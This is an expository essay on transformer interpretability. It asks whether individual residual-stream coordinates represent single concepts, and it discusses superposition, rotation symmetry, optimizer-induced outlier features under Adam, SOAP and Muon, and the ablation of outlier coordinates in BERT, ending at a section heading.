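# Whether a Single Coordinate of a Transformer's Activations Can Stand for a Single Concept

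## What would it mean for one coordinate to stand for one concept?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. It takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained networks, and they try to find out what those numbers represent. In the simplest case, each number would represent one concept. For example, entry 217 would be high when the text is French, and entry 218 would be high when a quotation is still open. Alternatively, every number might reflect many concepts, and each concept would be represented by a weighted sum across the whole list.

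The answer determines which research methods make sense. If individual coordinates are arbitrary, studying them one by one reveals nothing that studying random weighted sums of them would not, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. If they are not arbitrary, methods that ignore the choice of axes miss real structure.

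### The residual stream and its coordinates

One example is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token in an embedding table. A second table adds information about the token's position. The lists then pass through twelve blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) part. The attention part moves information between positions. Each of its twelve heads computes a weighting over the current and earlier tokens and brings in a mix of information from their lists. The MLP part works on each position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a weight matrix to get 3,072 hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden value individually, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers.

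Neither part replaces the list it started from. Each adds its output to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the rule for one block, which in simplified notation (leaving out a rescaling step before each part) is

new *h* = *h* + attention(*h*) + MLP(*h* + attention(*h*)),

where *h* is the list at one token position. This running total is the residual stream. After the last block a readout matrix, the unembedding, takes one weighted sum of the 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the larger the sum, the more probable the token. Researchers can also apply this readout to the stream after an earlier block, a technique called the logit lens, which *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) lists among the standard tools for interpreting a model's intermediate states. Either way the readout works with weighted sums, and nothing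 in it requires a single entry to mean anything.

A *coordinate* is one of the 768 entries as the model stores them, and the 768 axes together form the *native basis*. A *direction* is any list of 768 weights, scaled so that its length is 1. The value of the stream along a direction is the weighted sum of the coordinates, so a coordinate is the special case with weight 1 on one entry and 0 on the rest. An *MLP neuron* is one of the 3,072 hidden values in a block, taken after the nonlinear function. De Varda and colleagues also use "neuron" for a coordinate, whereas *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word for axes that the architecture sets apart from other directions.

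A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction, and the stream is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. What counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues use the term for a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also awkward here, because it assumes that features end up in single units when there is enough room. They consider two alternatives. Counting any function of the input would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and counting only properties that people understand would exclude structure that nobody has understood yet. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead define features as the units that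 do not break down into simpler independent factors. Whether a coordinate stands for "one" concept depends partly on which definition is used.

### Local and distributed codes

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, disagreed about what a unit should stand for. Plunkett (1988), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, describes a local code as one in which a single unit stands for an entire concept. In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

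Paul Smolensky described the distributed view geometrically in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). The same network state can be described by the activity of each unit (neural coordinates) or by the strength of each meaningful pattern (conceptual coordinates), and the two sets of axes need not line up. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) credit that chapter with the idea behind their method, that a basis not aligned with individual units can reveal interpretable structure.

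Smolensky later described the activity of a single unit as a "subsymbol", a constituent finer than the concepts people consciously use, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He held that one ordinary concept typically corresponds to many subsymbols. On this view, a unit can be meaningful even if it matches no concept that has a name.

Neuroscientists have debated much the same question about neurons. De Varda and colleagues cite cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at one orientation, and neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that fire for one particular person, whatever format that person is presented in. But in recordings from the frontal lobes of macaques, many neurons respond to several task variables at once and change their tuning with the context.

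### Misalignment and superposition

Researchers call a unit *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones, like the units in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. A coordinate can become polysemantic in two different ways, and two dimensions are enough to show both.

Suppose a model has two coordinates and two features, "the text is French" and "the text is computer code", each either absent (0) or present (1). French has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and code has the direction (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are perpendicular, but both lie 45 degrees off the axes.

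| Features present | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| code | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Coordinate 2 rises for both French and code. Coordinate 1 is 0 for a text with neither property and also for a text with both, such as a program with French comments. But the two coordinates together determine both properties. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which keeps all lengths and angles the same, the first new coordinate equals 0.71 × coordinate 1 + 0.71 × coordinate 2, which is exactly the French value. The only problem was that the features were misaligned with the original axes, and the rotation fixes this completely.

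If we add a third feature, "the text is a legal document", but keep the two coordinates, the three directions cannot all be at right angles. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, with French at (1, 0), code at (−0.5, 0.87) and legal at (−0.5, −0.87). French lies exactly on the first axis, but a code text or a legal text also moves coordinate 1, to −0.5. If code and legal are both present, the coordinates are (−1, 0), and reading along either feature's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0), and the text looks like one with none of them. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because the three directions stay 120 degrees apart. This arrangement, with more features than dimensions and directions that are not orthogonal, is called *superposition*.

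Elhage and colleagues give an algebraic test for superposition. If the columns of a matrix *W* are the feature directions, the representation is in superposition when *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse. For French and code alone, *W*ᵀ*W* is the identity matrix, which is its own inverse. With the legal feature added, the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, so every row sums to zero and no inverse exists.

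Superposition does little harm when the features rarely occur together. When only French is present, the false readings for code and legal are −0.5 each, and a step that sets negative values to zero removes them. Each pair of features can also interfere much less in a space with many dimensions than in this two-dimensional example. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

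In both cases, someone who looks at one coordinate at a time sees a number that responds to unrelated inputs, so polysemanticity does not prove superposition. (Superposition does imply polysemanticity, because with more features than coordinates, some coordinate has to respond to more than one feature.) The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues this for MLP neurons and describes other ways polysemanticity can arise. A small network can approximate the product *x* × *y* using the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Its units then respond to both inputs, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has enough room for both. Training can also settle on a solution that works well but happens to mix features. Bereska and Gavves mention that noise during training, such as dropout (randomly switching off units), can encourage a network to spread one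 feature over several units. The essay allows that superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity in practice, and it gives no clear demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

For coordinates of the residual stream, though, misalignment is a more plausible explanation for polysemanticity than it is for MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues classify the stream as a representation without a *privileged basis*, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes features more likely to align with the axes than with any other directions. If that is right, even a model with only a handful of features would have polysemantic coordinates. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, presenting polysemanticity as a consequence of the freedom to change basis. That explains the example with two features but not the one with three,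 where every choice of axes leaves a mixture.

To fix misalignment, researchers only need to find better axes, as many as there are coordinates. To address superposition, they need more directions than there are coordinates. Sparse autoencoders are meant to supply these directions. They are networks trained to rebuild the activations from a few entries of a larger dictionary.

### Four kinds of sparsity

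"Sparse" has already done some work above, and arguments about coordinates use the word in four senses that do not imply one another.

*Feature sparsity* means that few features are active on any one input. A paragraph of tax law contains no chess notation, Korean or DNA sequences, so any features the model has for these are at zero. When features are sparse, superposition causes little interference between them.

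*Code sparsity* means that few coordinates are far from zero on any one input. The vector (0, 0, 1, 0) is sparse and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is not, although both have length 1 and either could result from a single active feature. A model can therefore have very sparse features but a dense code if the features' directions are diagonal to the axes.

*Readout sparsity* means that whatever uses a feature reads it from few coordinates. A sparse probe is an example: a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept, with permission to look at only a few units. If it does nearly as well as a classifier that sees all of them, a few units suffice to detect the concept. (Whether the model's own later layers use those same few is another matter.)

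*Weight sparsity* means that most of the weights are exactly zero. If 99% of the weights from the residual stream into GPT-2 small's MLP neurons were zero, the average neuron would take its input from about eight of the stream's 768 coordinates. In an ordinary trained model, practically every neuron has a nonzero weight for all 768.

### Four claims about a coordinate

The claim that a coordinate stands for a concept can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often mistaken for evidence for another.

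1. The coordinate differs statistically from a random direction.
2. Similar coordinates recur in independently trained models.
3. The coordinate responds to one concept and to nothing else.
4. Changing the coordinate changes that concept and nothing else.

To establish a statistical difference, a researcher compares the coordinates with random directions in the same activations on some statistic, such as the variance or the frequency of extreme values. Because this test uses no information about what a coordinate represents, it can't show what the coordinate represents. For example, a coordinate could have a huge value on every input without representing any concept. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that earlier work had described the privileged basis of trained models only as a set of axes with anomalous statistics, without giving them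 a functional role.

Testing for recurrence requires at least two models and a comparison that depends on the axes. De Varda and colleagues match each unit of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another on one set of sentences, then measure the correlation of the matched pairs on sentences not used for the matching. They repeat this after rotating the second model's axes at random. If the native axes match no better than the rotated ones, they are arbitrary. This control is essential because two models can have the same geometry without sharing any coordinates. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained separately on different languages. A single rotation maps one model's representations onto another's so well that, for English and French, the best match is the right one 98.1% of the time at layer 8. At every layer, the result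 is well above that without the rotation. Common similarity measures based on distances between points would detect this agreement but not the difference in axes.

Recurrence does not show that a coordinate stands for one concept either, because two models might learn the same mixture. Testing selectivity, the third claim, requires a labelled concept and a broad sample of inputs. The coordinate must be high when the concept is present and only then. The sample has to cover the coordinate's whole range. In the three-feature example, coordinate 1 is positive for French and never for code or legal texts. A researcher who collected only the inputs with the highest values would call it a French coordinate and miss that it goes negative for the other two. A polysemantic coordinate fails this test but need not be arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues observe that a unit may respond to several things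 and still favour some information more than a random combination of all units could.

The fourth claim is causal, so observation cannot settle it. A coordinate may track a concept perfectly while no later layer uses it, or while the model keeps a second copy of the concept elsewhere. Testing the claim requires changing the coordinate and checking that everything that should stay the same does. In the 45-degree example, a French text is at (0.71, 0.71). Setting coordinate 1 to zero moves it to (0, 0.71), which halves its component along the French direction and introduces an equal component along the code direction.

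Geiger and colleagues work through a case of this kind in a tiny network that should return "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network adds them, subtracts 1.8 and returns "true" if the result is positive. On the input (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, so the result is −1.2 and the network correctly returns "false". If the first hidden unit stood for the first input, replacing its value with 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1), should make the network behave as though both inputs were 1. Instead, the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the swap, and forward again afterwards, gives 0.08, which is correctly "true".

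*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general formula for such a swap:

*h*new = *Q*⁻¹((1 − *D*) *Q* *h*target + *D* *Q* *h*source).

Here *Q* is a rotation, and *D* selects which of the rotated values to take from the source run. The causal claim about a single coordinate corresponds to the case where *Q* leaves the axes unchanged and *D* selects one entry. Geiger and colleagues instead search for *Q* by gradient descent. In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of items match, meaning that both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal items, they found a rotation under which every swap had the predicted effect. Such a result is strong evidence that the network represents the concept somewhere in those units, but it doesn't show whether any single coordinate would have passed the same test.

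## Does anything in a transformer make its coordinates special?

Geiger and colleagues had to rotate the hidden values back after each swap, because the next step of their tiny network used the original axes. In a transformer's residual stream, a researcher can leave the rotation in place and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match. The coordinates then change completely, but the model's outputs stay the same. This is the main argument that single coordinates have no particular meaning. It holds for the architecture, with small exceptions, but some coordinates in trained models clearly stand out, and most of the evidence suggests that the training procedure is the cause.

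### The symmetry, step by step

Each part of the model reads the stream *h* by multiplying it by a matrix *A*, and writes to the stream by multiplying its own result *z* by a matrix *B* and adding *Bz* to *h*. In an MLP, *A* and *B* are the matrices before and after the nonlinear function. We can use any rotation matrix *Q*, for which *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix, to change the model as follows.

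1. Replace every embedding *e* with *Qe*. The stream now starts at *Qh* where it used to start at *h*.
2. Replace every reading matrix *A* with *AQ*ᵀ. The part receives *AQ*ᵀ*Qh* = *Ah*, the same numbers as before, so its attention weights and its MLP neurons do not change.
3. Replace every writing matrix *B* with *QB*. The stream becomes *Qh* + *QBz* = *Q*(*h* + *Bz*), which is the old sum in the new axes.
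4. Do this in every block, and replace the unembedding *U* with *UQ*ᵀ. The final scores are *UQ*ᵀ*Qh* = *Uh*, as before.

In the two-coordinate example, a French text was at (0.71, 0.71). A part of the model that detects French would multiply these coordinates by the weights (0.71, 0.71) and add the products, which gives 1. Rotating both the text and the weights by 45 degrees moves them to (1, 0), and the result is still 1.

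Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this for transformers in *SliceGPT*. The whole stream must use the same rotation, because step 3 adds two lists that must share their axes. To use a different rotation for each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the stream past the block. The number of coordinates can also change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to matrices that map the stream into a larger space, which gives a wider model that computes the same function.

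The derivation leaves out the rescaling step before each part, which is the only nonlinear operation on the stream itself. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides *h* by the root mean square of its entries. This number depends only on the length of *h*, which rotations preserve, so rescaling and rotating give the same result in either order. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which does depend on the axes. But a reading matrix then multiplies the result, so we can instead multiply each column of that matrix by the corresponding gain and set all the gains to 1. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also moves the gains into the matrices this way.

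LayerNorm, the older variant used in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. This erases whatever the stream contains along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which makes that direction different from all others. But the direction lies at the same angle to all 768 axes, so the subtraction doesn't single out any coordinate. If only one entry of the stream is nonzero, that entry loses just 1/768 of its value. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns the model into one with RMSNorm, and then rotate it freely.

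They did this with real models to compress them. They rotated the stream so that its axes followed the directions in which the activations vary most, then deleted the axes with the least variation. For Llama-2 70B, a 25% cut raised the perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 3.32 to 4.60. When they tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm without rotating first, the perplexity was in the thousands after just a few columns. So even the weakest native coordinates contain something the model needs, as expected if information is spread over all of them.

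The symmetry shows that every trained transformer has infinitely many equivalents, one for each rotation. Training is equally likely to produce each of them only if the initial weights, the arithmetic and the rule that updates the weights all treat the axes like any other directions. Random Gaussian initial weights meet this condition.

### Coordinates that should not stand out

Tim Dettmers found that large transformers contain coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these extreme values lie on the axes. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would point in a random direction and contribute about 1/√*d* of its size to each of the *d* coordinates. In a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates, that is about 3% per coordinate, so no coordinate should be unusually large.

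They trained a model of that width with 200 million parameters and ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They counted any activation with an absolute value above 6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced an outlier at least once, and the number grew from earlier layers to later ones.

Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, taken across the coordinates of a single token. If *m* is the average of the token's 1,280 values *x*, this is

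kurtosis = average of (*x* − *m*)⁴ / (average of (*x* − *m*)²)².

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values because it uses fourth powers. Suppose 1,279 coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one is 30. The kurtosis is then about 220. A random rotation spreads the 30 across all 1,280 coordinates, contributing about 0.84 to each, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

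A stream made of many features with random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for any Gaussian. A standard way to pick a random direction in many dimensions is to draw every entry independently from a Gaussian and then rescale the list to length 1. Each feature therefore contributes Gaussian-looking values to the coordinates, and sums of Gaussian values are also Gaussian. A kurtosis above 3 means that the axes are special. A value of 3 doesn't show that they aren't, because features that lie on the axes would also give 3 if their strengths had a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues consider that distribution unlikely, since they expect many features to be absent on most inputs.

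The kurtosis of their model's activations, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3 across the layers. When they applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. The model therefore had a privileged basis, despite the symmetry of its architecture.

### Ruling out causes

Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm, the only operation in the forward pass that depends on the axes. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that does not subtract the mean and uses a single learned gain for all coordinates. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed.

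Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested a second cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so a model could benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. With the new normalisation, Elhage and colleagues could test this by rotating the trained weights. If the model relied on its axes to protect small numbers, a random rotation should raise its loss. The loss did rise on average, but by a tiny amount compared with the baseline of about 3.02, and changing the random initial weights affected it much more.

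Precision could still matter for the gradients during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every part rotates the stream with the same matrix when it reads and applies the reverse rotation when it writes. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and write uses its own random matrix. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, so a transformer evidently doesn't need special axes to learn well. Slight differences early in training disappeared within about a billion tokens.

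In both models, the kurtosis of the stream across coordinates was almost exactly 3. But the shared-rotation model still had outliers. After the rotation, just before the MLP's reading matrix, its activations were about as heavy-tailed as the baseline's, so the special axes had moved along with the weights. In the model with independent rotations, only small tails remained at this point, mainly in early layers. Apparently, each layer alone pushes activations only slightly toward its own axes, and large outliers form when all layers push toward the same axes.

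After ruling out the other causes, they turned to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the model stores its weights. It was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation they knew of. They called this a suspicion because they had reached it by elimination, could have missed another mechanism, and had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

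### Why SGD respects rotations and Adam does not

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest way to train a network. It computes the gradient *g* of the loss on a small batch of data and moves the weights *w* against it:

new *w* = *w* − *ηg*,

where *η* is the learning rate. Suppose the weights are stored in rotated form, as *Rw*. The chain rule makes the gradient *Rg*, so the update gives *Rw* − *ηRg* = *R*(*w* − *ηg*). That is the ordinary result, rotated. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, rotates in the same way. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give the formal proof. Two SGD runs that start from rotated copies of the same model, and see the same data, end with rotated copies of the same model.

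Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for the gradient and *v* for its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rule is

new *w* = *w* − *η* *m* / (√*v* + *ε*),

with a tiny constant *ε* that prevents division by zero. The squaring, the square root and the division all happen entry by entry, and none of them commutes with a rotation.

Suppose a model has two weights and the first gradient is (3, 0.1). SGD moves almost entirely along the first axis. Adam's first step, with bias correction, divides each entry by its own size, so it moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.19, −2.05) and Adam's step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. The loss surface and starting point are the same, but Adam's step has a different direction because it rescales the gradient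 along different axes.

Rotating the residual stream's coordinates by *Q* amounts to multiplying every matrix that reads from it, and that matrix's gradient, by *Q*ᵀ on one side. SGD doesn't favour any orientation of these coordinates, but Adam can.

### Changing the optimizer

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus compared training a small transformer (12 million parameters) with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. The training data was TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis across coordinates rose throughout training and ended above 100. With SGD plus momentum, it stayed at about 0, the value for a Gaussian.

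They regard this as conclusive evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis. The contrast is striking, but the two runs differed in more than how they treated the axes. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so its model had a very different training history. They also left open how the running gradient averages Adam keeps for each parameter pull features toward the axes.

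A better comparison would change only Adam's axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) does this with an optimizer called SOAP. SOAP uses the gradients to compute a set of axes suited to each weight matrix, as an older method called Shampoo does. It rotates the gradients into these axes, runs AdamW (the common variant of Adam) there and rotates the step back. Because the axes come from the gradients, they rotate with the stream.

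He and colleagues measure kurtosis differently. They take the root mean square of each coordinate over many inputs, then compute the kurtosis of these 768 sizes across coordinates without subtracting the average. If all coordinates are equally large, the result is 1. In a model with 125 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.001, the kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. The model trained with SOAP also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 14.80 against 15.40, so slow learning can't explain its lack of outliers. They saw the same pattern with another optimizer, AdaFactor, when they switched it from its normal axes to Shampoo's.

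They also varied the constant *ε*. When *ε* is much larger than √*v*, Adam's step is close to *m*/*ε*, which is SGD with momentum. If adjusting individual step sizes causes the outliers, a larger *ε* should shrink them, and it did. Raising *ε* from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ in the 125-million-parameter model lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6. A lower learning rate also reduced it. They split the change in kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate and found that most of the growth came from terms beyond the leading order, so outliers are mainly an effect of large steps. Kurtosis also rises during the training of the public Pythia models.

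Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, changed the axes even more simply. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, draws a random rotation for each group of weights at the start and keeps it fixed. At every step it rotates the gradient, runs Adam on it and rotates the resulting update back. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, Adam gave a kurtosis of 140 across a token's coordinates, while OrthoAdam gave 3.0 at nearly the same perplexity (26.8 against 26.6). RMSProp, which also adjusts the step size for each weight but keeps no average of the gradient itself, gave 70.5. After training for eight times as long, SGD gave 5.0 with momentum and 3.2 without it.

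### Adam is not the only cause

The models in that comparison were unusual in two ways. Their normalisation used a single gain for all coordinates, and their attention heads could give tokens a total weight of less than 1. Ordinary attention weights are computed with softmax and always add up to 1, even when no token is useful to the head. When Kaul and colleagues restored the usual separate gain for each coordinate, OrthoAdam no longer prevented outliers.

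| Kurtosis across coordinates | One gain per coordinate | One gain for all |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 230 | 140 |
| OrthoAdam | 381 | 3.0 |

Either source of axis dependence was enough to produce heavy tails, which were absent only from the model with neither. This fits the symmetry argument if we distinguish the function a model computes from its parameters. The gains can be folded into the next matrix, so they don't expand the set of functions a model can compute. But during training they are separate parameters, one for each coordinate. A rotated copy of the model would need a full matrix in their place, so even plain SGD treats the axes differently from other directions when it updates the gains.

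The effect of softmax is harder to explain. With OrthoAdam and a single gain but ordinary attention weights, the kurtosis was 323. In a longer run of the GPT-2 model, most of the kurtosis came from the first token of each text, which had a value of 446, against 20 for all other tokens. But in a 130-million-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture, OrthoAdam without the attention change left the kurtosis of the other tokens at about 170, the same as with Adam. Adding the attention change brought it down to 6.9. Softmax can't single out a coordinate by itself, because it acts on attention scores, which don't change when the stream is rotated, so something else in the set-up must make particular coordinates special.

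He and colleagues likewise conclude that extreme outliers come from a combination of the architecture and the optimizer. The type of normalisation made little difference to whether outliers appeared, and a version of RMSNorm without gains had the highest kurtosis of those they tried. Removing the normalisation layers, with some other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced the outliers. At 7 billion parameters and with AdamW, the kurtosis of a standard model exceeded 600, while the model without normalisation layers stayed below 10 and reached the same loss.

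### Muon and newer models

Many recent models use an optimizer called Muon for most of their weight matrices. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) describes it as the reference optimizer for the hidden matrices of small and medium-sized transformers, and *Motif 3* (2026) used it as the main optimizer throughout the training of a much larger model. Muon takes the singular value decomposition of the momentum matrix, *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, in which *U* and *V* contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths. It then uses *UV*ᵀ for the update, which makes all the strengths equal. If we rotate the stream by *Q*, *G* becomes *GQ*ᵀ = *U*Σ(*QV*)ᵀ, and the update becomes *U*(*QV*)ᵀ = *UV*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ. Muon's update therefore rotates with the stream, as SGD's does, but Muon learns about as fast as Adam.

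Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that training with Muon isn't enough to remove special axes. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis was about 1,819 with Adam and still 361 when Muon updated all matrices, including the embeddings. Common practice is to leave the embeddings to Adam, because running Muon on them is slow and gives worse results. Park and colleagues did the same but changed the model in two ways. They gave the normalisation a single gain, and they put a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the unembedding, which can spread outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates. With both changes, the excess kurtosis was 0.04. Their configurations with Adam on the embeddings but without the full set of changes had values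 between 67 and 1,575. A version with all the changes stayed free of outliers throughout training on a trillion tokens.

This agrees well with the results of Kaul and colleagues, who used a different optimizer at a tenth of the size. It also means that finding out whether a model's coordinates are special requires measurement, because the name of the optimizer in its documentation doesn't settle the question. According to *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), all developers of the highest-scoring language models who disclose their optimizer use a variant of Adam or Muon, and in the Muon models AdamW still trains the bias terms.

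Switching optimizers after training with Adam seems to have little effect on the special axes. One of the two LessWrong authors guessed that these axes would persist if training continued with SGD, because SGD neither favors nor disfavors axis-aligned features. Two studies of another optimizer, Muon, also suggest that switching has little effect. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) used Muon to continue training vision models that had started with AdamW, and large outliers remained in the feed-forward layers. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), language models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight tasks, slightly higher kurtosis on two and about the same on the other two.

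### Does Adam need the native axes?

Elhage and colleagues could rotate the stream in every layer without making training worse, but Maes and colleagues found that random rotations slow Adam down. They computed the gradients of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters as usual, rotated them, let Adam choose a step in the rotated axes and rotated the step back. When one rotation mixed all the model's weights with each other, training took 16% longer, and for a vision transformer it took 96% longer. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) report the same sensitivity in the NeurIPS version of this work.

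These results are compatible because the experiments used different kinds of rotation. The shared rotation of Elhage and colleagues doesn't affect Adam. Each part of the model rotates the stream before reading from it and reverses the rotation when writing to it, so its matrices receive the same inputs and gradients as in the baseline. Apart from rounding errors, the two models should learn identically. The experiment therefore tests the precision hypothesis in isolation, but it can't show whether Adam depends on the choice of axes.

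The independent rotations do change what Adam works with, but only within narrow groups of weights. Rotating the stream in front of an MLP's reading matrix mixes each neuron's incoming weights with one another, but not with the weights of other neurons or layers. Maes and colleagues also tested this kind of rotation and found that it did no harm, and their GPT-2 model learned slightly faster. The damage grew as the rotations mixed larger groups, and it was greatest when they mixed weights across the whole model.

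Adam's advantage, then, seems to come from giving different step sizes to different parts of the model. Maes and colleagues found that a global rotation made the values of *v* much more alike, because each rotated weight was a mixture of weights from across the model. This left little variation for Adam to adapt to. A rotation of the residual stream, by contrast, does not mix weights from different parts of the model.

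The match isn't perfect. On the writing side, independent rotations mix the weights that leave each MLP neuron, and Maes and colleagues found that rotations within such groups slowed training somewhat. Elhage and colleagues saw no lasting difference in loss, but a delay during training may not show up in the final loss. OrthoAdam raises the same issue. It rotates each group of weights as a whole, much like the rotations within layers that slowed GPT-2's training in the experiments of Maes and colleagues. Yet after 320,000 steps, a GPT-2 model trained with OrthoAdam reached a perplexity within 0.1 of one trained with Adam.

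The native axes aren't the best ones for Adam. When Maes and colleagues used axes from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient, recomputed every 200 steps, GPT-2 learned faster than it did without any rotation. SOAP's lower perplexity also supports this. So the special coordinates of the stream look like a side effect of a convenient way to store the weights, and there is no sign that they help training.

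### Special does not mean meaningful

High kurtosis is evidence for only the first of the four claims, that a coordinate differs from a random direction, and only for a few coordinates. In the example with one coordinate at 30, the kurtosis would be 3 without the outlier, so we learn almost nothing from it about the other 1,279. Each of them could stand for one concept or for a mixture of many.

Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outliers are meaningless. They observed that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input, and they take this as a sign that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimizer rather than features of the text. But a coordinate that is always large can still vary. If it were 29 for one kind of text and 31 for another, the kurtosis would hardly change, and a later layer could easily use the difference.

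## What do the outlier coordinates carry?

Researchers were studying extreme coordinates before anyone suspected that the optimizer caused them, mostly by deleting them and measuring how much worse the model performed. In trained models, some of these coordinates are large on every token and work like a constant. Others are large only on special tokens, such as the first one in a text. Others vary with some property of the text, which makes them the best candidates for standing for a concept. Deleting a coordinate of any of these kinds can do the model a lot of harm.

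### Deleting two coordinates from BERT

In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues studied BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. BERT applies LayerNorm to the stream itself at the end of every layer, with a learned gain and bias for each coordinate. They looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, which has 768 coordinates and 12 layers, has two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

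Setting a coordinate's gain and bias to zero in every layer keeps its output at zero. This changes 24 of the model's 110 million parameters.

| Coordinates set to zero | Loss on masked words |
|---|---|
| none | 2.30 |
| one at random | 2.31 |
| 381 | 2.44 |
| 308 | 3.32 |
| two at random | 2.31 |
| 308 and 381 | 4.53 |

In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, deleting one coordinate raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23.

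The two BERT coordinates aren't interchangeable. Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on several language tasks and then deleted one coordinate at a time. Without 308, the model lost 23.4 points on rating how similar two sentences are, but only 2.2 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Without 381, it lost 4.4 points on similarity and 22.2 on grammaticality. But when they deleted both coordinates *before* fine-tuning, the models scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points below the ordinary ones, so BERT can learn the tasks without these coordinates even though it normally depends on them.

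### A large coordinate can be uninformative

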